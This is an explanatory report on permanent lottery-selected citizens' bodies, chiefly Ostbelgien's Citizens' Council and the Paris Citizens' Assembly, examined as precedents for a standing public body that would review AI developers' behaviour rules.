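# Permanent government citizens' councils as precedents for standing AI bodies

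## What is a permanent citizens' council, and why consider one for AI?

A permanent citizens' council is a public body that chooses its members by lottery, a method called sortition, and continues after any one group of members leaves. Athens used sortition in the fifth century BC, and governments have returned to it over the past few decades, mostly through citizens' assemblies. In a citizens' assembly, randomly chosen residents hear evidence on one question, debate it over several days, give officials their recommendations and disband. A standing sortition body may be a single council or a recurring series of panels, but a fixed rule keeps new members coming. In the stronger versions, a response duty also requires officials to answer each recommendation and give reasons for any they reject.

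AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish behaviour rules, which describe how their models should act (for example, OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution), and they keep revising them. A single public consultation covers only one version, so it soon goes out of date. A standing body might be able to keep up, and governments have more experience with this than AI companies do.

### How the lottery works

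Organisers choose members through a stratified two-stage lottery. They invite a large random sample, then hold a second draw among those who accept, using quotas to match the population on traits such as age, gender, education and place of residence. They cannot simply seat whoever is drawn from the population register, because most people decline.

The first draw in Ostbelgien, the German-speaking community of about 80,000 people in eastern Belgium, is small enough to follow by hand. According to Chwalisz (2019), in *A New Wave of Deliberative Democracy*, the organisers sent 1,000 letters, 115 people said yes, and a stratified draw among those 115 produced 12 members. (The new council had 24 seats. Six of the others went to people from an earlier one-off assembly, and each of six political parties supplied one temporary member.)

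Quotas that make a panel representative also make individual chances of selection unequal whenever groups volunteer at different rates. Suppose, for illustration, that 70 of the 115 volunteers were men and 45 were women. With six seats for each group, every man would have about a 9 per cent chance of selection and every woman about 13 per cent. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes this conflict and presents algorithms, which many organisers now use, that bring the chances as close to equal as the quotas allow.

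*Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) offers an alternative that is easier to explain to a sceptical politician. The organiser draws a panel at random from the volunteers, discards it if it doesn't meet the quotas, and repeats until one does. Doing this literally would take far too long, so the paper's software uses a shortcut that gives the same result. It worked on 78 of the 86 real lotteries tested. Every panel that meets the quotas is equally likely to be chosen, so the organiser has no further decisions to make once the quotas are public.

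None of this eliminates self-selection. Ostbelgien's acceptance rate of 11.5 per cent was high. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) cites practitioners as saying that 2 to 5 per cent is typical. The same researchers analysed the lottery for Climate Assembly UK, a national assembly held in 2020. Its organisers wrote to 30,000 households, reaching an estimated 60,000 eligible people, of whom 1,715 (2.9 per cent) volunteered for 110 seats. The researchers estimate that highly educated, older, urban, male and non-white people volunteered at higher rates than others.

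Their remedy is to weight the second draw. Let *q* be the estimated probability that a person with a given set of traits accepts an invitation. Each volunteer's chance of selection is then proportional to 1/*q*, which offsets differences in how likely people are to volunteer. The most reluctant type of person in the British pool had a *q* of 0.78 per cent, and would therefore carry nearly four times the weight of someone with an average *q*. In a simulated population, this brought everyone's overall chance close to equal. The software that the organisers used at the time gave some people less than half of an equal share and others 1.3 times an equal share.

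The cancelling works only for measured traits. A farmer who volunteers for a climate assembly may well think differently about climate from the farmers who threw the letter away, and weighting for rural residents will not correct that. It also requires enough volunteers from each group. Climate Assembly UK asked volunteers how concerned they were about climate change, but only 4 people in its pool were "not at all concerned", while that group's share of the population entitled it to 6.5 seats. According to *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (2026), organisers have not often selected on political views, and the resulting assemblies have a political tilt.

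### From single assemblies to standing bodies

Most lottery-selected bodies have met once, on a subject that officials picked. A 2020 count for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, found 289 deliberative processes. Chwalisz, the count's lead author, could tie only 14 of them to any institutionalised practice. *Eight ways to institutionalise deliberative democracy* (Chwalisz, 2021) sorts institutionalised processes into eight models, which differ mainly in the job they give to the people selected by lottery.

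In Ostbelgien, a permanent Citizens' Council chooses topics for separate, temporary citizens' panels to deliberate on, and follows up on their recommendations. Paris has a rotating assembly of 100 members, who serve for about a year and take on several tasks themselves before a new group replaces them. Brussels runs deliberative committees in which 45 residents and 15 legislators work together on one topic. Toronto's city planning division had a panel of about 30 residents, who served for two years at a time and advised on planning questions as they arose. Before certain referendums, Oregon convenes a panel of about 24 voters, who study a ballot measure and write a statement of the key facts for other voters.

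In other models in the typology, the procedure is permanent but each group of citizens is temporary. In the Austrian state of Vorarlberg, 1,000 signatures can trigger a citizens' council that meets for about a day and a half. Bogotá has linked several assemblies in sequence, so that one sets broad objectives and the next turns them into policy proposals.

The 2021 guide is now out of date. *Can Citizen Participation Be Institutionalised?* (2025), a study by El Herfi, Kies and Paulis for Luxembourg's parliament, compares eight European cases more recently. The term "permanent" covers very different degrees of legal security. Ostbelgien's system is based on a decree of its parliament, and the Brussels committees are based on parliamentary rules of procedure. Germany's federal citizens' councils need a new Bundestag resolution each time, and the European Commission's citizens' panels have no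 formal legal basis. In all eight cases, the recommendations are generally not binding.

### Why make one permanent?

The most practical reason is follow-up. A one-off assembly has usually disbanded by the time officials decide what to do with its report, and nobody remains with the standing to ask. Ostbelgien's decree schedules this follow-up. Its seventh citizens' panel made recommendations on life in old age in November 2025, and the responsible committees responded on 4 March 2026, according to an agenda of the Parlament der Deutschsprachigen Gemeinschaft (2026), the community's parliament. Later panels can also return to a subject. The foundation Carnegie UK describes how a panel there proposed a partial ban on smartphones in schools in 2022, a later group argued for a total ban, and the total ban took effect in 2025. Governments elsewhere in Europe restricted phones in schools around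 the same time without any such panel, so the episode is better evidence that panels can pursue a subject over several years than that they influence policy.

A second argument is that a permanent council gives staff and members time to learn. Staff who run a lottery every year get better at it, and members with long terms can study before they advise. Toronto's panels spent their first three or four meetings only on learning. Chwalisz adds that a standing body costs less because nobody has to start from scratch. According to figures collected by El Herfi and colleagues, the Ostbelgien system costs about €90,000 a year, plus €50,000 to €150,000 depending on the number of panels, while the French climate convention cost some €6 million. That difference is probably due more to scale than to permanence, because the French convention was a national exercise that ran for months with a large staff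 of experts and facilitators.

A government that convenes a single assembly also chooses its timing and topic. President Macron started France's citizens' conventions after the yellow vest protests, when he had every reason to want one. A council with its own power to open a panel can raise a subject that officials would rather avoid, or raise it before they are ready. I think this is the strongest of the arguments in theory, though it depends entirely on who controls the list of topics.

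Rotation also involves more people over time, though slowly. In 2019 Chwalisz expected every resident of Ostbelgien to have received an invitation within a few years. The community has since reached its eighth panel, which has about 30 members, according to *Achte Bürgerversammlung startet*, a report by BRF, the region's German-language broadcaster. If every draw used 1,000 letters, as the first did, invitations for the eight panels would have reached at most a tenth of the population.

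A series of panels can represent people whom a single panel must leave out. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (Kalaycı and Micha, 2026) gives a toy example with four seats and four groups, which make up a half, a quarter, an eighth and an eighth of the population. The largest group gets two seats and the next gets one. The two small groups must compete for the last seat, but over two panels each can have it once. But panels in a real system discuss different things, so a small group that has its seat in the year of the housing panel may care far more about next year's panel on schools.

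The main worry about a permanent council is that routine or officials will capture it. In Ostbelgien, full-time officials run the lotteries, serve the council and organise the panels, and they remain when the members leave after 18 months. Replacing a third of the council every six months is meant to stop it from becoming another political chamber, but it also means that the citizens are always newer to the work than the officials. A council can also suffer if officials lose interest. Chwalisz reports a suggestion, based on Toronto's experience, that a panel needs at least three terms to become part of an organisation's working culture and stop depending on one champion.

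Small changes can unintentionally shift control of a citizens' council. Five years after the founding decree, Ostbelgien's parliament revised it to let parliament's presiding board propose topics, with the council choosing among three proposals, BRF reported. All the parliamentary groups agreed to the changes. This may simply tie the panels more closely to decisions parliament is about to take, or it may gradually return control of the agenda to officials. Routine decisions can also weaken selection by lottery. When members of the long-running British energy panel dropped out, its organisers recruited seven replacements through targeted market research methods.

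### What a standing body would do for AI

A standing body on AI behaviour rules would first identify the questions that need public judgement as well as technical skill, such as how a model should treat a lawful but risky request, or when it should withhold an opinion on a political dispute. Its members, or a panel they convened, would hear from the developer's staff and from critics, then make recommendations. The developer would have to give a reasoned answer to each. When the rules were next revised, the body would check what had changed in the text and in the models' behaviour, and decide what to take up next. AI companies have run public-input experiments, but this body would work continuously and have a right to a response.

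The main precedents are seven public bodies. Ostbelgien's council is still active and is taking residents' suggestions until 18 December for a panel in autumn 2027, according to BRF's *Bürgerrat Ostbelgien sucht neue Themen für Bürgerversammlung 2027*. The evidence on some of the others is older, and Madrid's body barely got started.

| Place and body | Founded | Size | Host institution | Latest reported status | Source for status |
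|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ostbelgien, Citizens' Council | 2019 | 24, plus temporary panels | Community parliament | Active in late 2026 | BRF |
| Paris, Citizens' Assembly | 2021 | 100 | City council | Listed as permanent in April 2026 | de Azevedo and Gölz |
| Brussels, deliberative committees | 2019 | 45 residents and 15 legislators | Brussels parliaments | In place in October 2025 | El Herfi and colleagues |
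| Vorarlberg, citizens' councils | 2011 (first regional council) | Varies | State government | In place in October 2025, procedures under review | El Herfi and colleagues |
| Toronto, Planning Review Panel | 2015 | 28, later 32 | City planning division | Second term ended in 2019, no third reported by 2021 | Chwalisz |
| Oregon, Citizens' Initiative Review | 2011 | About 24 per review | State referendum process | Official part of the process in 2019 | Chwalisz |
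| Madrid, Observatory of the City | 2019 | 49 | City council | New city government announced its abolition in October 2019 | Chwalisz |

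## How does the Ostbelgien council work?

Ostbelgien's parliament makes law on education, health and several other matters for nine mostly rural municipalities. Its politicians wanted a citizens' council even though most members of the parliament have another job and meet their voters in everyday life. Frustration with politics was growing and turnout was falling despite compulsory voting, according to *Designing a Permanent Deliberative Citizens' Assembly* (Niessen and Reuchamps, 2019). The paper gives a detailed account of how the council came about, but Niessen and Reuchamps were both among the experts who designed it.

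### From a trial panel to a decree

The idea came from outside the region. In 2011 Ferdel Schröder, then president of the parliament, attended the G1000, a large meeting of randomly chosen citizens held while Belgium was struggling to form a government. Schröder wanted something similar in Ostbelgien but died in January 2013, before it could be set up. In 2016 members of parliament visited participation projects in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and the next year they tried one themselves.

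In September 2017, the trial panel of twenty randomly selected residents spent two days discussing policy for young children. The research institute that recruited them worked from the telephone directory, and few people responded. After the first round of deliberation, the government published a plan for early childhood that it had prepared beforehand, which annoyed some of the members. Participants, politicians and academic observers still judged the panel a success. Parliament discussed the recommendations with the members that October. It met them again a year later to review what the government had done, and the permanent model kept this one-year check.

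The push for something permanent came from Minister-President Oliver Paasch, the head of the government. He had read *Against Elections*, in which the Belgian historian David Van Reybrouck argues for using selection by lottery in political institutions, and met Van Reybrouck in Berlin in December 2017. The G1000, which Van Reybrouck had co-founded, had by then become an organisation that advises on such projects, and in 2018 parliament asked it for a design. It assembled fourteen experts from Belgium and abroad, including Chwalisz. They interviewed the leaders of all six parties in parliament, then worked out a model over three days in July 2018 in Eupen, the region's seat of government. Parliament's staff based a draft decree mainly on their report.

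Two parties objected, for opposite reasons. The Christian Democrats (CSP), the largest party in the region but in opposition at the time, thought the plan institutionalized citizen participation too much, and preferred panels that parliament would call when it needed them. Vivant, a small party that Niessen and Reuchamps describe as antisystem, thought the plan did too little to oblige politicians to act on citizens' recommendations. The other four parties introduced the decree without them.

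Both decided to support the decree on the day of the vote, 25 February 2019. Vivant's two members voted against the articles on choosing topics and on how parliament handles recommendations, and abstained on six others, but the decree as a whole passed unanimously. Niessen and Reuchamps think it helped that an election was three months away, since opposing a plan for more citizen participation just before an election would have been risky. If they are right, the parties liked the idea less than the unanimous vote suggests.

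Politicians and experts proposed, designed and set up the model without involving residents. Niessen and Reuchamps acknowledge the paradox of a participation scheme that citizens neither asked for nor helped to shape.

### The council, the panels and the secretary

The system has a Citizens' Council, its temporary panels, and a permanent secretary. The council and the panels divide the work so that the people who choose a question do not also answer it.

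Under the 2019 decree, the council's 24 members make nearly all the organising decisions. They decide how many panels to hold within the legal limits, choose the topics (who may propose them is disputed) and word the question. They also set each panel's size, dates, programme and budget, and choose the facilitators and experts. After the first transitional group, only people who have served on a panel can join the council. Members originally served for 18 months. The chair, who only runs the meetings, changes every six months, alternating between a man and a woman.

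The council tries to decide by consensus. If it can't, two thirds of those present can decide, as long as more than half of the members attend. With 13 members present, nine votes are enough. At least 16 members must attend to set the question for a panel. If a proposal falls short of two thirds, the council postpones it until the next meeting.

Each panel has 25 to 50 members. The secretary draws them from the municipal registers, and the draw must balance age, gender, place of residence and social background. Anyone aged 16 or over who lives in the region can take part, including foreign nationals, so the pool is wider than the electorate. Elected politicians, judges and holders of various senior public posts cannot take part. The council may also exclude someone with an unusually large personal interest in the topic, but it must give reasons, and the person can appeal to parliament's presiding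 board.

A panel needs much broader agreement than the council does. If it can't reach consensus, it can adopt a recommendation with a four-fifths majority, and four fifths of the members must be present. When all members of a 30-person panel are present, seven can block a proposal. Members who lose a vote can attach their own statement. The high threshold makes it hard for a politician to dismiss a recommendation as the view of a narrow majority, but it may also push a panel towards wording vague enough for everyone to accept.

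Vagueness was in fact an early problem. According to Velghe, Bottin and colleagues (2025), in *The Ostbelgien Model*, parliament found many of the first recommendations too imprecise to turn into law, and others asked for things that already existed to some degree. Inexperience could explain this as well as the voting rule does. The organisers responded by encouraging panels to explain the reasoning behind each recommendation, so that legislators could work with the intention even where the wording was unusable. (Velghe and colleagues belong to the university team that observes the system for parliament, and the team includes Niessen and Reuchamps.)

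The permanent secretary works on parliament's staff. Parliament's most senior official appoints the secretary, but the council supervises the secretary's work and can issue instructions. The secretary prepares and carries out the council's decisions, organises the panels, manages the money and reports on what has happened to past recommendations. Anna Stuers, who previously worked for the region's youth office, got the job in 2019 and still had it in November 2026, as a photo caption in BRF's *13 Empfehlungen* shows. By then she had served several times as long as the original council term.

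Members are volunteers who receive a fee, with travel costs paid on top. The decree set the fee at €37.50 per meeting and linked it to a price index, which had raised it to €64 by 2019. The fee doubles for meetings of more than four hours. For the seventh panel, the Parliament of the German-speaking Community announced about five Saturday meetings from 9 a.m. to 4 p.m. At the 2019 rate, fees for a panel of 30 on that schedule would total about €19,000.

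Each year the secretary drafts a budget and the council adopts it, but the budget takes effect only if parliament's presiding board approves it. If parliament lost interest, it could therefore shrink the system considerably without repealing the decree.

### What changed in 2024

The 2019 decree required one to three panels every calendar year. This was too much for the staff and the council, who had to follow up on several sets of recommendations at once. In 2024 parliament changed the requirement to five panels per five-year legislative term.

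The same amendment dropped the requirement that a proposal from residents have 100 signatures, which few proposals had ever collected. Velghe and colleagues report that at least one of the topics chosen must now come from parliament's presiding board. The amendment also tied council terms to the schedule of the panels, as Pesch reported for BRF, so the 18-month term in the original text no longer applies.

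Practice has also moved away from the 2019 text, this time in the council's favour. Under the decree, the council learns about progress from the secretary's regular reports. Velghe and colleagues found that it now regularly arranges informal meetings with ministers and committee chairs, and that its representatives sit in on committee meetings to make sure politicians understand what the panel meant. The council has thus given up some control over topics, a loss written into the decree, and gained some influence over follow-up. That influence rests on custom, which a less friendly minister could stop observing.

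### How parliament has to answer

The drafters did not think they could make the recommendations binding. In Belgium only parliaments and governments may exercise legislative power, and lawyers read Article 42 of the constitution as forbidding anyone to dictate how a representative votes, as Clarenne (2023), in *Der deutschsprachige Bürgerdialog aus rechtlicher Sicht*, explains. What the drafters could do was to oblige parliament to respond. Under the 2019 decree, this happens in five steps:

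1. The panel sends its recommendations to parliament's presiding board, which passes them to the responsible committee.
2. The committee holds a public session. A delegation from the panel presents the recommendations and discusses them with the committee and the minister. Every other panel member receives an invitation.
3. The committee and the minister write an opinion on the recommendations, stating whether and how the authorities should carry out each one. They have to justify every rejection separately.
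4. At a second public session, the committee presents this opinion and discusses it with the panel members.
5. Within a year of that session, the committee holds a third one, on what has been done so far. It can agree to hold more.

Most of the pressure on politicians comes from the public sessions. A politician who wants to reject a recommendation has to explain why, in person, to the people who wrote it, and the region is small enough that they may well meet again. The decree doesn't set a standard for the reasons or a penalty for poor ones.

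Under the decree, the council's formal task is to follow up on the recommendations that the committee has agreed to carry out, and that task excludes rejected ones. Vivant therefore had a point, because a majority that dislikes a proposal can reject it by giving a short written justification and attending two meetings.

The first panel made 14 recommendations on care, which drew a range of responses. According to BRF, care homes now have to set up a council of relatives and residents, as the panel had asked. At the time of the closing debate, the government was still planning a scholarship scheme to keep nurses in the region, and a proposal on combining work with training had led to open disagreement.

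In a debate on a later panel, reported by BRF, Mechtilde Neuens said that some recommendations cannot be carried out within the "implementation year" and asked the government to keep reporting on them afterwards. Neuens, a Socialist member of parliament, had earlier taken part in the citizens' dialogue.

Even this limited duty may go further than the constitution permits. The Council of State, which advises on draft legislation in Belgium, never examined the decree. The drafters avoided a review by having members of parliament propose the text. Katrin Stangherlin, a lawyer who was one of the fourteen experts, later wrote that the initiators feared an opinion that would end the project.

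In December 2020 the Council of State did give an opinion on a similar proposal from Wallonia, Belgium's French-speaking region, which had taken Ostbelgien as its model. It raised no objection on this point because the citizens would have no power to decide anything and the Walloon parliament would not be obliged to take up their recommendations. Ostbelgien's parliament is obliged to do so. Clarenne considers the question open but thinks the decree is defensible, because parliament can reject any recommendation and the citizens have no role in the legislative procedure itself. Still, the doubt concerns the duty to debate recommendations and answer them with reasons, which is the part of the model most worth copying.

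### The sixth panel from start to finish

The sixth panel considered how schools in Ostbelgien could teach emotional skills to prepare pupils for the future. The council chose the topic in March 2024, according to BRF. A regional election and a change of government followed, so a newly elected parliament had to deal with the panel's recommendations.

The recommendations reached parliament on 19 November 2024, according to the online file of the committee responsible for education (Parliament of the German-speaking Community, *Ausschuss III*, 2025). By 9 January 2025 the committee was discussing a draft opinion on recommendations 1 to 18 with the minister, Jérôme Franssen, and planned to finish a week later, according to minutes in the file. Franssen had led the CSP's parliamentary group in 2018, when the party thought the model went too far. He was now helping to write the official response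 to a panel.

If parliament followed the decree, the first public session took place before the committee wrote its opinion, probably in the seven weeks between those two dates. The second session would have been in February 2025 or later, because the third was due within a year of the second.

During the rest of 2025 the committees worked on the recommendations they had accepted. In March the social affairs committee heard from the region's childcare centre about them. On 22 May the education committee discussed social and emotional skills with a professor from the University of Oldenburg, and the Parliament of the German-speaking Community lists three members of the Citizens' Council among the guests. Three council members and the secretary also attended a hearing with the region's teacher-training college in September, probably as part of the same follow-up. In December the social affairs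 committee heard about an interim discussion of the recommendations. The council members' attendance at these meetings supports what Velghe and colleagues wrote about the council's growing role.

The education committee held the third public session on the evening of 5 February 2026. The Parliament of the German-speaking Community had scheduled four hours for it. The committee approved its final report on 19 March, and the full parliament adopted it on 30 March.

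The whole cycle took two years, including sixteen months after the panel handed in its work. Council members' terms can therefore end before a cycle they started is complete. A member who helped choose this topic in March 2024 and served no longer than the original 18 months would have left by September 2025, before the third public session.

### The panels so far

Eight panels have now delivered recommendations. The first two dealt with health care and inclusive education, according to Gebauer, Sautter and Reuchamps (2022). Later topics include digital participation (fourth panel), the integration of immigrants, pupils' emotional skills (sixth), life in old age (seventh) and spatial planning (eighth). Most of these topics are everyday responsibilities of the regional government. Integration was the most obviously divisive topic, and after the debate on that panel's work, members of parliament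 agreed that they could trust a panel with sensitive subjects.

The seventh panel presented its recommendations on 17 December 2025, according to a session list of the Parliament of the German-speaking Community. The committees presented their opinion eleven weeks later, on 4 March 2026. In May the social affairs committee was still working on the subject and heard from organisations that run social meeting places. If parliament keeps to the one-year limit, the third public session will take place by early March 2027.

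The eighth panel began on 12 September 2026 and met five times. It had to recommend how the region should use its land without overburdening infrastructure, nature and village communities, and how to make village centres attractive places to live again. The youngest member was 17. Viktoria Lindenlauf, a 31-year-old member, told BRF that the group had always reached consensus despite disagreements, and that flooding had made climate change a central concern.

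In early November the panel handed 13 recommendations to Paasch, to the council's chair and to the president of parliament, Patricia Creutz-Vilvoye, who also belongs to the CSP. It will present them at a public committee session on 14 December. If the committees work as fast as they did for the seventh panel, their opinion will be ready in early March 2027, and the third session could be as late as March 2028. The council plans to choose the topic for the autumn 2027 panel early in the new year, while it is still following up on the recommendations of two earlier panels.

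## How do proposals of the Paris assembly become city law?

As well as making recommendations, the Paris Citizens' Assembly can write its own resolution (*délibération*) and have the elected city council vote on it. In Ostbelgien, a citizens' panel submits recommendations and waits for parliament to answer. If the Paris council adopts the assembly's resolution, it becomes city policy, but it can't change national law. The assembly has used this power twice, for a plan on homelessness in 2024 and one on public participation in 2025. The city does not seem to have recruited new members since then.

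Residents had more say in creating this body than people in Ostbelgien had in creating theirs. In 2019, at the end of President Macron's national consultation, the Great Debate, the city asked 30 residents chosen by lottery how it could involve the public better. One of their suggestions was a permanent assembly, according to *The “Assemblée Citoyenne de Paris” as an institutionalized model of deliberative democracy*, by the non-profit Federation for Innovation in Democracy – Europe (FIDE). FIDE proposed a design in 2021 at the city's request. The parties negotiated the assembly's details, and the council founded it by majority vote on 14 October 2021.

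### How the city fills the 100 seats

The city recruited its first cohort mainly from the electoral rolls. It drew 10,000 names at random from about 1.35 million, according to *Paris*, an overview by Mehr Demokratie, a German group that campaigns for direct democracy. The rolls leave out 16- and 17-year-olds and anyone without EU citizenship, although FIDE described the assembly as open to any resident over 16.

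Non-EU residents and 16- to 18-year-olds have had reserved seats since the second cohort, for which the city government invited non-EU residents to apply (Ville de Paris, 2023). Ville de Paris' guide for candidates, *L'Assemblée citoyenne de Paris en 8 questions*, describes how seats were filled in the third cohort: 15 went to non-EU residents, five to 16- to 18-year-olds who held the city's citizen card, and 80 to people from the electoral rolls. A bailiff supervised the final draw, which balanced the group by gender, age, education and district, with places for poorer neighbourhoods.

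The reserved seats are less random than the others. Voters receive an invitation without applying, but non-EU residents have to hear about the call and fill in a form before the draw. The teenagers come from people who had already signed up for a city card. France has no population register like the one Ostbelgien uses, so the city probably had no list of non-EU residents to write to. An open call is better than excluding them, but it will tend to attract people who already follow city politics.

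Members meet roughly once a month during their year of service and receive €49.60 per half-day, the rate for jurors in French criminal trials.

### What the assembly can put to the council

Members can question elected officials at an evening forum held about once a month, before the council meets. Under the 2021 model, as FIDE describes it, the assembly could also propose topical questions for the council itself. In 2025 the third cohort asked that the forum be allowed to draft such a question or be given speaking time in the council, which suggests that its questions had rarely reached the council.

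The assembly can also submit a *vœu* (wish), a formal request to the city that has no legal effect even if the council adopts it. The first cohort submitted three, on teaching young children to read, speeding up energy renovation, and a street code to protect pedestrians. The council adopted all three unanimously. Rival parties can agree more easily on a request than on a binding text, so the unanimity isn't strong evidence of the assembly's influence.

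A draft resolution carries more weight. Article 15 of the council's rules of procedure allows the assembly to submit one a year, through the deputy mayor responsible for citizen participation. FIDE describes this as a text that "needs to be put to a vote", though the council can reject it. But the sentence of Article 15 that the city cites in its resolutions sets no deadline and provides no other route if the deputy mayor delays or refuses. The city executive presented the 2025 text to the council on the assembly's behalf, as a resolution of the executive signed off in the mayor's name. The assembly is therefore entitled to a vote only if the executive submits its draft to the council.

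The way the assembly prepares a resolution has changed since 2021. In the original model, a separate jury of 17 residents would study a topic for up to three months, and the assembly would turn the jury's report into a bill. By the second cohort, assembly members were doing the research themselves, on a topic they picked from the executive's shortlist.

### The homelessness bill

The second cohort began in July 2023. The mayor's team gave it a choice of policing, homelessness or advertising in public spaces as the subject of a resolution. Members voted for homelessness, and about 40 of them joined the working group on it. Another group worked on greening the city's streets, a subject the assembly had chosen itself. The fullest account of what followed on homelessness is DemocracyNext's *How a permanent Citizens' Assembly in Paris passed a bill into law*, an interview with Elian Belon, the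 city official who served as the assembly's secretary general.

The group first had to work out what the city could do. Belon estimated that about 50,000 people in Paris had no fixed address, many of them in shelters. The city's latest one-night count had found 3,600 people sleeping on the streets. Members learned that about 18,000 homes in the city are permanently vacant, and that the national government is responsible for emergency housing.

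Over several months, the citizens heard more than 30 witnesses. Partway through, they told officials they wanted to see more for themselves, and they went on seven site visits in all. They wrote an interim summary and discussed it with city staff, councillors and the mayor. After further hearings and deliberation, they had 43 recommendations.

Assembly members then held three drafting sessions with politicians and civil servants. They went through the recommendations one at a time, asking what was possible and how soon. Some discussions were tense and ran over time. They merged or discarded recommendations until 20 measures remained, and agreed on the wording "down to the comma", as Belon put it.

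The working group took the text back to the full assembly, which discussed, amended and unanimously approved it. Two members then presented it to the council's committees and to the council. Opposition parties could attend every plenary meeting of the assembly, so they knew roughly what to expect. The city had announced the debate for the end of June 2024, during a snap parliamentary election campaign, and the council adopted the bill on 10 July.

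One measure extends the city's support for young people leaving care from age 18 to 25, because many people on the streets grew up in care. Others deal with social workers' conditions, social housing and a reception centre for people newly arrived in France. The bill also calls for 3,000 more emergency housing places, though the city can only press the national government to provide them.

### Did joint drafting weaken the bill?

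Joint drafting produces a text that officials can use. In Paris, officials pointed out vague recommendations while members could still rewrite them, whereas Ostbelgien's parliament could object only after a panel had handed in its work. Chwalisz, in *From Recommendations to Implementation*, argues that the extra sessions also save time later, because officials don't need months to study and answer a finished report.

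The departments that told members what was feasible would also have to carry out the measures, so a department that disliked a measure could call it too expensive or legally impossible. A resident who has studied the subject for a few months will find that hard to dispute. The unanimous final vote doesn't rule this out, since members who were unhappy with the compromise may still have preferred it to having no bill.

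A recommendation dropped during drafting also never reaches the council, so no politician has to reject it in public, whereas in Ostbelgien a committee would have to. In 2021 Paris promised a written response to everything the assembly produces, and a second response a year later, but that promise doesn't clearly cover ideas that members gave up along the way.

Nobody outside the process seems to have compared the 43 recommendations with the 20 measures. Belon ran the assembly, and Chwalisz helped to design it and founded DemocracyNext, which published the interview. Both describe the sessions as a success, but neither says how many ideas the group merged and how many it dropped, so the cut from 43 to 20 could be mostly merging or a serious loss.

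The bill is mixed evidence on whether officials removed expensive proposals. They evidently did not remove all of them, since supporting care leavers for seven more years will cost the city money. But the most ambitious figure in the bill is its demand for 3,000 emergency places, which someone other than the city would have to pay for.

A simple safeguard is to publish what the citizens wrote alongside what the council votes on. The next cohort's resolution did this by including the citizens' opinion as an annex.

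### The third cohort's "new powers"

The third cohort first met on 19 September 2024. Eight days later, it chose one of four proposed subjects, which was how to let residents take part continuously in the city's decisions, at every level from the neighbourhood up. Members thought randomly chosen residents had the most to add on this question, according to the text they produced, the Assemblée citoyenne de Paris's *De nouveaux pouvoirs pour décider des Parisiennes et Parisiens* (2025).

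Forty-eight of the 100 members took part in the workshops. They held 44 hearings between October and March. Sixteen of the hearings were with staff from city departments, seven with academics and only four with elected politicians. Members therefore learned a good deal about the city's participation schemes from city employees, some of whom probably ran those schemes.

The council adopted the resolution in July 2025. The resolution's 20 measures include choosing the members of the city's youth council and its council of European residents by lottery, and paying them. Former members of the assembly have a right of follow-up, which lets them check on the city's promises, and the measures extend this right to other participatory bodies. The city's participation department would collect what residents say in consultations, meetings and complaints, and send councillors a summary every year.

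Few of these measures create new powers. Residents could suggest questions for the city's local referendums, but the executive would still choose the question and would only have to explain its choice publicly. Some measures extended work already under way, such as a booklet recording volunteers' skills that the city was testing and planned to introduce in 2026. The members wrote that they had set out to improve existing schemes before proposing new ones, so this overlap is not necessarily a sign of officials' influence.

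In one place, the wording is weaker in the articles the council voted on than in the explanation. The assembly wanted district mayors to commit to creating their own citizens' assemblies, but the corresponding article gives them only the "possibility" of doing so. As the members acknowledged, this is because the city can't legally force its districts to set up participatory bodies.

The assembly also made 16 demands of the national government. The homelessness bill had included such demands among its 20 measures, but this time the assembly put them in a separate annex that needed no vote, which makes it easier to see what the city itself had agreed to do. The final article makes spending on the city's commitments subject to later funding decisions.

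### Assemblies in the districts

A working group of assembly members, district politicians, officials and representatives of local bodies met twice to follow up on the proposal for district assemblies. The group produced a draft framework, Ville de Paris' *Création d’Assemblées citoyennes d’arrondissement* (2025), which the council later adopted, according to Mehr Demokratie.

A district that wants to call its body a citizens' assembly must give each cohort at least 22 members, who serve for 10 to 18 months and hold no elected office in the city. At least 70 per cent must be chosen by lottery, and the rest can be volunteers or members of neighbourhood councils. The smallest permitted assembly therefore has at least 16 members chosen by lottery and up to six others. Those six could have a lot of influence, because any who already sit on local committees will know the officials and the procedures.

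Either the district's executive or the assembly's members can choose the topic. An assembly can put wishes and resolutions to the district council, which must regularly report on what it has done about them. The framework lets each district decide how often to report.

The 11th district adopted a charter for its own assembly in May 2025, before the city-wide resolution passed. According to Mehr Demokratie, councillors there argued over whether to pay members when volunteers on neighbourhood councils are unpaid. Supporters of payment replied that the city asks people chosen by lottery to take part, so it owes them something it does not owe volunteers.

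### Since the 2026 election

The new city council elected Emmanuel Grégoire as mayor on 29 March 2026, with 103 votes from its 163 members, according to Ville de Paris' *Emmanuel Grégoire officially elected mayor of Paris* (2026). Grégoire, a Socialist, was first deputy to the previous mayor, Anne Hidalgo, whose administration created the assembly, so the change of mayor did not bring in an opponent of the assembly.

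Grégoire had made child protection a priority after reports of sexual and other violence against children in the city's after-school care. The city set up a citizens' convention on the subject, with 80 parents drawn by lot from 1,500 volunteers. They met on three evenings and four weekend days in May and June, visited five schools and heard from a panel of children. Their report, Ville de Paris' *Convention citoyenne sur la protection et les temps de l’enfant à l’école* (2026), recommends stricter checks on staff and more adults per child. A four-day school week had 77 per cent support, though the parents said they had reached no clear consensus on the week's length.

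The convention was separate from the assembly. When the parents explain its origin, they cite the after-school scandal and pressure from families, and don't mention the assembly. The city also selected members differently, admitting only parents, and gave them a single set of questions to answer. This made the process fast. The council debated the report on 15 July, less than four months after Grégoire's election, whereas each of the assembly's resolutions took most of a year.

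But a temporary body has no guaranteed role once its work ends. The parents' report demands a follow-up committee from September 2026, made up mainly of convention members. The assembly's former members already had a right of follow-up.

There was no public sign of a fourth cohort by early December 2026. In July 2025, as the third cohort was finishing, Ville de Paris' *Livret de suivi des mesures citoyennes* (2025) still described the assembly as permanent. On the previous pattern, new members would have started in September 2025 and been halfway through their work at the municipal election, so a delay until after the election would have made sense. It is harder to explain why there was still no sign of a new cohort more than eight months after the new mayor took office.

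The city has kept other participatory bodies going. In October 2026, it was inviting applications for the youth council's 2027 cohort (Ville de Paris, *Candidatez au Conseil parisien de la jeunesse*). Ville de Paris' *Suivez en direct le Conseil de Paris de novembre 2026* (2026) lists the priorities for the 2027 budget among the highlights of the November council session, but not the assembly.

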